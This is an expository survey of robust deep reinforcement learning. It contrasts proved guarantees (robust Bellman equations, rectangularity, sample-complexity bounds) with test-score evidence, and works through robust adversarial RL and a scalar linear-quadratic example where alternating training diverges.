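# Performance guarantees in robust deep reinforcement learning: what is proved, what is only tested, and why the two rarely meet

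## Robust reinforcement learning and what counts as a guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards to make a series of decisions. Training mostly happens in a simulator or on recorded data, because trial and error on a real machine costs money and can break things. The trained program is then used in the real world, which the simulator only resembles. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists friction, mass, sensor noise, action delay, terrain and lighting among the things that may differ for a mobile robot, and notes that programs trained in the ordinary way can fail dramatically even when the differences are mild.

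Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce decision rules that still work well when the environment differs from the one they were trained in. Some researchers train neural networks against adversaries or in varied simulators and report test scores. Others prove theorems about how far a learned rule can fall short of the best possible one, under assumptions that are hard to check for a neural network. Both groups call their results robust, but they make very different claims, which take some formal background to tell apart.

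### Markov decision processes, ordinary and robust

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot. The decision maker picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. These probabilities form the transition model. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on the current state. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network.

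The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ is the return one can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\right]$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Theorists would call a theorem that limits a policy's loss to 150 a vacuous bound, because it is true but useless when the loss can never exceed 100.

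Given the transition model, finding the best policy is routine. Under the Bellman equation, the best value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of acting optimally from the next state on, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. One starts with any guess at the values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guess converges to the correct values at a known rate.

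In practice nobody has the transition model, only an estimate of it. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the fact that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in that estimate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report whose journal version came out in 2005, makes the same complaint about the habit of treating estimated probabilities as true ones. Their remedy is to put a set of models in place of the single model. The nominal model is the one that generates the training data. The uncertainty set holds all the models against which the policy should hold up, and it is usually a ball of some radius around the nominal model. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst model in the set, and the aim is to make that as large as possible:

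$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ V^{\pi,P}(s)$$

Iyengar reads the formula as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the model under which that policy performs worst. The adversary's choice is the inner minimisation. The formula covers environment shift, which is a change in how the world moves from state to state. An observation perturbation changes what the policy sees but leaves the true state and the dynamics alone, and it needs different mathematics.

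The robust problem has a Bellman equation too. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the best robust value after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

The only new element is the minimum, which replaces the expected value of the next state with the lowest expected value that the set permits. Each pass still shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. The change also adds little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that for one family of sets robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost", and Iyengar reported that his own families multiply the computation by a factor that typically grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

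### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation does not hold for every uncertainty set. Iyengar's proof requires rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice of probabilities for one state and action does not restrict its choices anywhere else. The set for the whole problem is then a product of separate sets, one per state-action pair. The worst case is a minimum over the next transition and all later ones together. Later transitions do not affect the present reward, and the adversary's present choice does not restrict its later ones, so this joint minimum can be written as a minimum over the next transition of an expression that already contains the minimum over later ones. Applying this step backwards from the end of the problem gives the equation. Iyengar faulted an early report by Nilim and El Ghaoui for writing down a recursion of this kind without showing that its solution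 was the robust value.

Rectangularity is a strong assumption and often a false one. For example, a drone might fly out along a street and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. It is on time with probability $p$ on the way out and $1-p$ on the way back, where $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Whatever the wind, the expected number of on-time legs is one. But a rectangular adversary may reverse the wind at the halfway point, so that each leg is on time with probability 0.4 and the expected number falls to 0.8. Friction, mass and most other physical constants are like the steady wind, since they take one value everywhere. A rectangular set that contains the true possibilities can only understate a policy's worst-case performance, but using it can also lead to choosing a cautious policy over one that would have done better in every real wind. Iyengar warned that his model of the adversary "is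 not always appropriate".

Theorists accept rectangularity for computational reasons. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets the inner minimisation is NP-hard even for one fixed policy, so no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. They also proved that the best robust policy may have to randomise and remember the past. A slightly weaker form, s-rectangularity, keeps the independence between states but lets the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that these two forms are the only tractable ones without assumptions about the rewards, so a theorist who wants an algorithm with a proof for arbitrary rewards has little choice but to assume one of them.

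### A case with two actions

A problem with a single decision shows how much the choice of uncertainty set matters. A risky action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. A safe action always leads to a state worth 85. Under the nominal model, the risky action is better because its expected value is 90, compared with 85 for the safe action.

Now let the uncertainty set be a ball around the nominal model in total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move up to 0.1 of probability from good outcomes to bad ones. We first assume that it can only use successor states that were already possible after the chosen action. The risky action's value falls to 80, because the chance of reaching the good state drops to 0.8. The safe action's value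 stays at 85, because it has only one successor.

If the adversary may instead send any action to the worthless state, the risky action is still worth 80, but the safe one drops to 0.9 × 85, or 76.5. The risky action is therefore the robust choice again.

| Models considered | Risky action | Safe action | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 90 | 85 | Risky |
| Radius 0.1, no new successor states | 80 | 85 | Safe |
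| Radius 0.1, worthless state reachable | 80 | 76.5 | Risky |

The last two rows would differ at any radius between 0.05 and one third, not just at 0.1. The safe action wins above 0.05 when the uncertainty set allows no new successors, but only above one third when the worthless state is in reach. A report that a method "chose the robust action" here is therefore mostly a report about the set.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence, the two common alternatives to total variation, become infinite when a model gives any probability to an outcome that the nominal model excludes. A ball in either divergence therefore implicitly excludes new successor states, and the safe action keeps its value of 85 at every radius. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, explicitly assume that no model in the set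 adds successor states, which requires an extra condition for total variation. Without this assumption, a program that learns by interacting with the nominal environment may need exponentially many samples, because it may never encounter the states that determine the worst case. This is a good theoretical reason to make the assumption, but it is not evidence that the safe action cannot fail in a way that never appeared in training.

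### Five kinds of claim

Even for a fixed set, guarantees about the policy vary in strength. The weakest is asymptotic convergence, meaning that the method approaches the best robust policy as the data and the number of updates grow without limit. It doesn't bound how far the policy is from the best one after any finite amount of data. Panaganti and colleagues describe the earlier provable methods for linear function approximation as having only this guarantee.

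A common guarantee for methods that adjust a network in small steps is convergence to a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves the objective. The policy at that point can be much worse than the best policy. When the policy is trained against an adversary, the adversary may also have reached only a local worst case, and then even the policy's own robust value is unknown.

A finite-sample guarantee is what most theorists would like. After a stated number of samples, and with a stated probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

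$$V^{*}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\le\varepsilon$$

where both values are robust values and $V^*$ belongs to the best robust policy. The inequality is a suboptimality bound. It compares the policy with the best one available and is silent on how good the best one is. If every policy fails badly under the worst model, so may a policy with a perfect bound.

A certificate is a proved lower limit on the performance of one finished policy under disturbances of a given size. Policy smoothing provides such certificates for trained networks. A certificate does not show that the policy is near the best, so a mediocre controller can have an excellent one. For someone about to switch on a machine, a certified return of 40 out of 100 may well be more useful than a proof that the policy is within 60 of an unknown optimum.

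Test scores are average returns under conditions that the experimenters picked. Apart from sampling noise, the lowest score can only match or overstate the worst-case return over the uncertainty set, because the worst condition may be one nobody tested. Most work in deep robust reinforcement learning relies on test scores. Panaganti and colleagues review the well-known deep methods up to 2020, including adversarial training, and write that these works offer no theoretical guarantee on the performance of the learned policies.

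### Completeness and concentrability

A finite-sample guarantee is easiest to prove when a table can hold one entry for each state and action, but few problems are small enough. If a robot's posture and motion take 17 numbers to describe, and each number's range is divided into ten intervals, the table must cover $10^{17}$ states. Function approximation replaces the table with a parametric function, linear or neural, fitted to data. Proofs for this case usually rely on two assumptions.

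Completeness requires that applying the robust Bellman update once to any function in the family gives a function that is also in the family, or close to it. Panaganti and colleagues measure closeness by the mean squared difference over the data and write $\varepsilon_c$ for its largest value. The condition matters because the method updates and refits many times, and if an update leads out of the family, the next round starts from the resulting error. Adding capacity does not reliably help, because a bigger network can represent more functions, but the update of each new function must also fit in the family. Ghosh and colleagues write that common function classes are not closed under robust updates, and that earlier work avoided this problem by assuming small discount factors or linear transition models.

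Concentrability requires that, for every policy, the share of time the policy would spend on a given state and action is at most a fixed multiple of that pair's share of the data. If some policy would spend a tenth of its time on a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data, the multiple must be at least 100. Panaganti and colleagues define the constant $C$ as the square of this multiple, so $C$ would be at least 10,000. The condition covers even policies that nobody would deploy, and a log of sensible driving covers very little of what a foolish driver would run into. Their condition is milder than it could be, though, because it counts only the visits that policies would make under the nominal model.

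### What a bound for a deployed policy needs

A proved bound applies to the policy that will run on the machine only if five conditions hold. If any of them fails, the theorem applies to a different policy or a different environment.

1. The uncertainty set has to contain the environment in which the policy will run. Learning theory takes the set as given, so this has to come from knowledge of the application. Iyengar builds his sets from statistical confidence regions, and these do contain the true model with a chosen probability, provided the future resembles the period when someone collected the data. A worn joint or a new floor breaks that condition.

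2. The method has to solve the inner minimisation. For a table and a simple ball this comes down to a search over a single number for each state and action. Adversarial training puts a second neural network in charge of finding the worst disturbance, and if that network does its job poorly the policy looks more robust than it is.

3. The error from function approximation has to stay under control. Completeness is the usual way to secure this.

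4. The data have to cover what matters, and for a robust value that includes transitions that are rare under the nominal model and common under the worst one. Concentrability handles this by assumption. A learner that gathers its own data has to find such transitions for itself.

5. The optimiser has to find the policy that the theorem describes. Proofs tend to speak of the exact minimiser of some loss, or of an algorithm that nobody runs at scale.

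The fifth requirement gets the least attention, perhaps because the mismatch is between two sections of the same paper. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about it in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They want a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its worst single cost under a limit, for every model in the set. They prove that the exact solution of a substitute problem exceeds the limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$, and they cite a convergence rate for robust natural policy gradient, an algorithm that solves the substitute when there are finitely many states and actions. Their own tasks have large state spaces and continuous actions, so they train instead with PPO, a popular method that clips each change to the policy to keep it small. Neither the cited rate nor the proved bound covers the trained network.

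### The tabular yardstick

In the tabular case, four of the five requirements can be met in full, and only the choice of uncertainty set stays open. The tabular case is therefore the natural baseline for other results. The theory assumes a generative model, which in this field means a simulator that can be started in any state, with any action, as often as one likes. The method draws the same number of transitions for each state-action pair, counts how often each successor appears, puts the ball around those frequencies, and iterates the robust Bellman equation. The simulator provides coverage, the table leaves no approximation error, and the inner minimisation is a small search. For total variation, Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any planning method whose error on the estimated model is below roughly $(1-\gamma)^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples per pair. Robust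 value iteration reaches that accuracy quickly.

The remaining question is how many samples this takes. For an ordinary, non-robust problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions the answer is known up to constants and logarithms. One needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

transitions in total to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. With 1,000 state-action pairs, $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an error of 1 on the scale of 100, that is a billion. Robustness multiplies the figure by a factor that depends on the set. Chen and colleagues give the factors for total variation and chi-squared, following theorems by Shi and co-authors. For KL sets the best current results are those of Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. Below, $\sigma$ is the radius and $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability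 in the nominal model. The last column works the factors out for $\gamma$ = 0.99, $\sigma$ = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.01, again without constants and logarithms.

| Set | Factor that suffices | Factor that any method needs | Worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac{1-\gamma}{\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}}$ | the same | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | $1+\frac{\max\{\sqrt{\sigma},\,\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}$ | $1+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}$ | 11 to 33 |
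| KL, radius below 1 | $1+\min\{e^{\sigma/p},\frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{p},\frac{1}{p}\}+\frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}$ | $\max\{1,\frac{\sigma e^{\sigma}}{1-\gamma},\frac{\sigma^{2}(1-\gamma)}{p}\}$ for $\sigma\ge 1-\gamma$ | 11 to 64 |

Surprisingly, a robust policy can take fewer samples to learn than an ordinary one under total variation (the first row), a tenth as many in this example. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of the robust values, which makes them easier to estimate. The range narrows because at every step the adversary can divert a share $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, whatever the policy does, so events far in the future matter much less and the values of different states move closer together. With chi-squared sets, the shape of the ball depends on its centre, and a small error in the estimated frequencies can shift the worst case considerably.

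A larger uncertainty set can be easier to learn with. Standard inequalities between the three measures place the chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 inside the KL ball of radius 0.1, which lies inside a total-variation ball of radius 0.22. The total-variation ball is the largest of the three and by far the easiest to learn with. It is also the only one that can add new successor states, so the easiest guarantee to obtain may be for the set that reverses the ranking of the two actions above.

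The sample bounds for KL sets are still improving. The best earlier upper bound had a factor of $1/(p(1-\gamma))$, which is 10,000 with the numbers used here, and Wang and colleagues reduce it to 64. Their bounds also settle the case where the radius is at least $\log(1/p)$. The adversary can then force any possible successor, however unlikely, so the learner only has to find out which successors are possible. About $SA/p$ samples are both necessary and sufficient for this, regardless of $\varepsilon$.

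All these counts grow in proportion to the number of states. The robot described by 17 numbers has $10^{17}$ states, so the counts are impractically large whichever uncertainty set is used. A simulator would also have to be able to start in each of those states.

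## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, on simulated robots and on a linear system

HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has a state of 17 numbers, too many for the table-based methods above. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to control it and four other simulated robots while a second network pushed the robots off balance. Researchers still train controllers this way, as in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which applies the scheme to small aircraft with PPO as the optimiser.

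### Forces in place of modelling errors

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning draws on H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. If the real floor is rougher than the simulated one, the robot moves as if something were pulling its feet backwards, so an error in the friction coefficient amounts to a missing force. Pinto and colleagues thought it infeasible to list every physical parameter that might differ between simulator and reality, so they added forces to the simulator and trained a network, the adversary, to choose them.

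Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning makes training a game between two policies, an agent and an adversary. At every time step, both observe the state and act. The agent controls the robot's joints, and the adversary applies forces at fixed points on the robot's body. The agent receives the task's reward, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward.

Training starts from random weights for both networks and alternates between two phases. In the first, the adversary's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the agent's weights to raise the return, using fresh simulator runs for each update. In the second, the agent's weights stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the return. The optimiser is TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how much each update can change a policy's action probabilities. The algorithm as written repeats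 the two phases until convergence, but the experiments repeated them 500 times, or 100 times on the easiest task.

The adversary's maximum force plays the same role as the radius of an uncertainty set. When it is zero, the method is ordinary training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task. They also warn that an agent trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to its particular pushes. However, their own method fixes the adversary during each of the agent's training phases, and the length of these phases turns out to be important.

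### Scores on five robots

The tasks are to balance a pole on a cart (InvertedPendulum) and to move forwards with HalfCheetah, a swimming chain of three links (Swimmer), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a two-legged walker (Walker2d). Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts and compared them with policies that TRPO had trained without an adversary. When they tested without any disturbance, the adversarially trained policies had the higher average score on four tasks, and on the pendulum the two methods did equally well. The best single policies differ less:

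| Task | Best policy, TRPO alone | Best policy, with adversary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | none |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | +7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −1% |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 | +8% |

On Hopper, training with the adversary raised the average performance over the 50 runs and reduced the variation between them, but it did not improve the best run. Part of the benefit therefore seems to be that fewer training runs go wrong.

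To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues froze the trained policies and trained new adversaries against them. The adversarially trained policies held up better, which is not surprising because they had been trained against similar adversaries. A more demanding test removed the adversary and changed the physics. No policy had been trained with a changed mass or friction coefficient. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the torso (of the pole, for the pendulum), then the friction coefficient, and then both together on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They left Swimmer out because neither change affects it much. Adversarial training gave higher scores for most combinations of mass and friction, but the advantage is hard to quantify because they report these results as curves and heat maps.

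### What is missing for a bound

Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that a policy that withstands all disturbances will also withstand changed physical conditions. One can check this for a single rigid body. A body of mass $m+\Delta$ that accelerates at rate $a$ under a force $F$ satisfies $ma=F-\Delta a$, so the extra mass has the same effect as an extra force $-\Delta a$. But this force has to act where the extra mass is. The mass tests on Hopper and Walker2d changed the torso's mass, while the adversary in those two tasks could push only on the feet. In general, no force on the foot of a jointed robot moves all its parts the way a heavier torso would, so these policies did not learn to carry a heavier torso by practising with an equivalent force.

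Friction fits the scheme better because it acts at the feet, although the adversary can imitate it only up to its force limit. A proof of coverage would have to show, for each robot and a stated range of masses and friction coefficients, that the adversary could always have applied the missing force. Pinto and colleagues do not attempt such a proof, and it would probably fail for the torso.

Even when forces are the only disturbances considered, the inner minimisation is only approximate, because TRPO trains the adversary from one random start and may stop at a local optimum. The return against that adversary may therefore be higher than the robust value, and the method gives no bound on the difference.

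There is also no proof that the alternation converges. Pinto and colleagues aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), one of many extensions of the method, states the standard result that such a pair exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The robots have continuous states and actions, so this result does not cover them. Even where an equilibrium exists, the players may not find it by taking turns. Suppose that one player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If the players take turns with small gradient steps, the pair circles this point without ever reaching it.

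Games between neural networks are much harder to solve than this one. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) notes that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in the worst case when the payoff is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, as is usual with policy networks. *UACER* (2025) replaces the single network that estimates returns with an ensemble, but it still trains the two players alternately and still counts convergence as a problem to overcome.

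### A system with one state variable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested the alternation on problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the two players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. The equilibrium is known from control theory, and the gradients can be computed exactly, without sampling. Under standard conditions, the equilibrium is the only point where both gradients vanish, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. Any failure must therefore come from the alternation or its starting point.

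Their smallest example has a single number $x$ as its state:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t$$

Here $u$ is the agent's action and $w$ is the disturbance. Each step costs the agent $x^2+u^2-2.0736\,w^2$. The agent minimises the total and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary for the force it uses, which takes the place of a force limit. Both players follow linear rules, $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so each policy is a single number and the system becomes

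$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

The state shrinks to zero if the multiplier in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and grows without limit if it lies outside that range. When both players do nothing, the multiplier is 2.7, so the state grows. The equilibrium is at $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$.

The obvious starting point is a controller that stabilises the undisturbed system, such as $K=-4.6$. With $L=0$ its multiplier is 2.7 − 2.07 = 0.63, so the state shrinks by 37% per step. If the adversary then pushes with a constant force of size 1, the state settles at 0.15/(1 − 0.63), or about 0.405, where each push offsets the decay. At that point, the state and the agent's action add (1 + 4.6²) × 0.405², or 3.64, to the adversary's objective per step, while the penalty for pushing subtracts only 2.07. The objective therefore rises by 1.57 on every step, indefinitely. A stronger push always makes it rise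 faster, so there is no best disturbance against this controller.

The same calculation for any stabilising $K$ gives the gain, the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance into cost, with both measured as root mean squares:

$$g(K)=\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|2.7+0.45K|}$$

The adversary's profit is unlimited when the gain exceeds $\sqrt{2.0736}=1.44$. Zhang and colleagues call a controller robustly stabilising if its gain is below this limit. Their definition uses a matrix equation that covers systems of any size, and it reduces to this inequality for one state variable. At $K=-4.6$ the gain is 1.91, so the controller is not robustly stabilising. Any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stabilising. The equilibrium controller has a gain of 1.08, so it meets the definition.

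Zhang and colleagues started the alternation at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$ and let the adversary move first. Even with a step size of $10^{-10}$, $L$ rose steadily past $2.47$, beyond which the state grows without limit. The total cost is no longer well defined there, and training cannot continue.

### Why full alternation fails from a good start

The controller $K=-6.6$ passes the test with a gain of 1.37. It overcorrects slightly, with a multiplier of −0.27, so the most damaging push changes direction at every step. The adversary now has a best response, $L=-2.56$, and Zhang and colleagues found that 100 gradient updates were enough to reach it.

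The agent then takes its turn, with the adversary fixed at $L=-2.56$. The cost of a step is $(1+K^2-2.0736\times2.56^2)\,x^2$, or about $(K^2-12.6)\,x^2$. The table shows what happens as the agent lowers its total cost, starting from $x=1$.

| $K$ | Multiplier with $L=-2.56$ | Multiplier without adversary | Cost per step, divided by $x^2$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 31.0 | 54 |
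| −5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | 1.13 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −3.6 | −54 |

The adversary's force is proportional to the state, so a larger state means a larger penalty on the adversary, and that penalty is subtracted from the agent's cost. Once $K$ is above −3.55, the penalty exceeds the agent's other costs, and the agent does best by keeping the state large for as long as possible. The total cost falls without limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, where the state stops shrinking, and there is no local minimum along the way to stop the descent. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent's updates eventually lead into the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

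Well before that point, the controller can no longer stabilize the system without the adversary. At $K=-3.5$, the state still decays to zero in training, but it grows by 13% per step when the adversary is switched off. The pushes that were worst for an overcorrecting controller help stabilize the system when the control is weak, and the controller now depends on them. Pinto and colleagues had warned of this kind of overfitting to a fixed adversary, but their own alternating training can produce it if a phase lasts long enough.

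### The double loop

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose recomputes the adversary after every small step of the agent. It needs a robustly stabilising $K_0$ to start from. An inner loop holds $K_n$ fixed and updates $L$, starting from a value such as zero, until it reaches the best response $L(K_n)$. The agent then takes a single step,

$$K_{n+1}=K_n-\eta\,\nabla_K C(K_n,L(K_n))\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

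and the inner loop starts again. $C$ is the expected total cost, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Sigma$ measures the spread of the states that the system visits. Dividing the gradient by this spread makes the step a natural policy gradient step.

Starting from $K=-6.6$ with a step size of 0.005, the first step gives $K=-6.37$. The worst disturbance changes from $L=-2.56$ to $L=-1.03$, so the old adversary is no longer the worst case after just one step. The cost under the worst disturbance drops from 54 to 44, toward the equilibrium value of 34.

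Their theorem states that if $K_0$ is robustly stabilising and the step size is small enough, $K_n$ converges to the equilibrium controller at a rate of $O(1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of outer steps. A companion lemma shows that every controller along the way is robustly stabilising too, which would be important if the learning took place on a real machine. The permitted step size depends on $P$, the cost of $K_0$ under its worst disturbance. For the scalar system the condition is

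$$\eta\le\frac{1}{2\,(1+0.45^2\tilde P)},\qquad \tilde P=\frac{P}{1-0.15^2P/2.0736}$$

With $P=54.1$, this allows step sizes of up to 0.018. If its own step size is small enough, the inner loop converges faster than the outer one, with its error shrinking by a constant factor at each update.

This is a much stronger guarantee than convergence to a local optimum, since the resulting controller is the best possible against the worst disturbance. The proof assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, exact gradients, an exactly solved inner loop and the existence of an equilibrium. Because the gradients are exact, the theorem doesn't establish how much data a learner would need. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) gives a nested algorithm that doesn't need a known model and provably reaches the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic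 game, again at a sublinear rate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang) proves that another two-loop method for linear systems converges globally and tolerates disturbances to the learning process.

An earlier guarantee helps explain why the alternation failed. Zhang, Yang and Başar reversed the order of the loops, solving for the agent in the inner loop and updating the adversary in the outer one. After each update, they projected $L$ back into a set where the penalty on the adversary's action stays below the penalty on the state, so the agent could never gain by letting the state grow. In the scalar system, this set would be $2.0736\,L^2<1$, or $L$ between −0.69 and 0.69. But the theorem also requires the equilibrium to lie in that set, and the equilibrium here has $L=0.88$, so the theorem does not cover this system.

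The double loop still has to start from a robustly stabilising controller. Zhang and colleagues obtain one by taking any stabilising controller and lowering its gain with gradient steps. In simulation this worked from $K=-4.6$, and even alternating one update per player then reached the equilibrium. They have no proof that the procedure always works, and no theorem for alternation with a few updates per phase, which is closest to what people run. In their simulations, such alternation usually converged from a robustly stabilising start, but it sometimes failed when the adversary made several updates per agent update.

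### Linear systems and real robots

One NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) wrote that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice, and asked why one would not use classical robust control when the system matrices are known. Another said that in their experience hardly anyone uses linear-quadratic controllers, because it is hard to express design requirements in them.

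In their reply, the three researchers suggested approximating a nonlinear system with several linear ones, solving each, and combining the controllers. They conceded that this would guarantee robustness only locally, not globally. They also agreed that classical methods work when the model is known, but argued that these methods are difficult to adapt to learning from data and scale less well to large systems.

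The objection weakens the theorem more than it weakens the counterexample. We can conclude little about a walking robot from a theorem that holds only for linear systems. But the counterexample rules out any general proof that the alternation converges from every stabilising start with any number of updates per phase, because such a proof would have to cover linear systems, where the claim is false.

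The failure on the linear system does not show that the 2017 training runs were close to failing in the same way. Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's force instead of penalising it, so their agent could not benefit from the adversary's penalties. Their episodes also ended after a finite time, and TRPO kept each update small. But in their setting too, success can depend on the starting policy and the length of the training phases. They started from random weights, which are unlikely to give a robustly stabilising policy, and users must choose the number of updates per phase without guidance from theory.

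### Later versions of the method

Several later methods try to improve the inner minimisation by training more than one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about a fixed, finite set of adversaries. The first assumes that for every possible adversary, the set contains one against which every agent gets the same return to within $\epsilon$. The theorem's conclusion, that an agent's worst return over the set is within $\epsilon$ of its true worst case, follows almost directly from this assumption.

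The theorem gives $r/\epsilon$ as the minimum number of adversaries, where $r$ limits how much the return can differ between two adversaries, but the accompanying text describes this number as sufficient. The size of such a set typically grows like $(1/\epsilon)^d$ for a family with $d$ parameters, and the adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained for HalfCheetah has more than 5,000 parameters.

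The second theorem draws the adversaries at random. For one fixed agent, the error stays below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of draws is at least

$$\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-c\,\epsilon)}$$

where $c$ is larger the more often a draw lands near the worst adversary and the less sharply the return changes around it. With $c\,\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 3,000 adversaries suffice. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, random draws will hardly ever land near a given point, and $c\,\epsilon$ would be far smaller.

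Dong and colleagues acknowledge that constructing the dense set is intractable and that a suitable distribution for the draws is hard to find. Their algorithm instead trains a group of adversaries by reinforcement learning, and neither theorem covers it. To keep the agent from becoming overcautious, they have it maximise its average return over the $k$ worst adversaries rather than its robust value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) had proposed averaging over the whole group. Dong and colleagues report that the worst-$k$ average gave more robust policies on several MuJoCo tasks.

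Other methods restrain the adversary. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that for systems that are hard to stabilise, it is easier to learn a powerful adversary than a stable controller. They derive a stability constraint from a limit on the gain, the quantity computed above for the scalar system, and impose it on both networks during training. A policy they trained in simulation flew a real quadcopter better than a PID controller, the standard industrial type. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses the squared gain as the objective, defined as the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance, so a stronger disturbance helps the adversary only if the cost grows by a larger factor than the squared disturbance. A limit on the gain bounds the harm a disturbance can do, so it is closer to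 a certificate than to a suboptimality bound.

Another way to stabilise the alternation is to make each side's response change gradually. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against an adversary that generates hostile trajectories and is penalised for straying from a reference model. It uses soft updates, which shift probability towards better choices without jumping to the single best one. For an idealised version of the game, the paper proves that the alternation converges with these updates, because each round shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed factor, as the Bellman update does for values. The equilibrium is that of the game with the penalty included.

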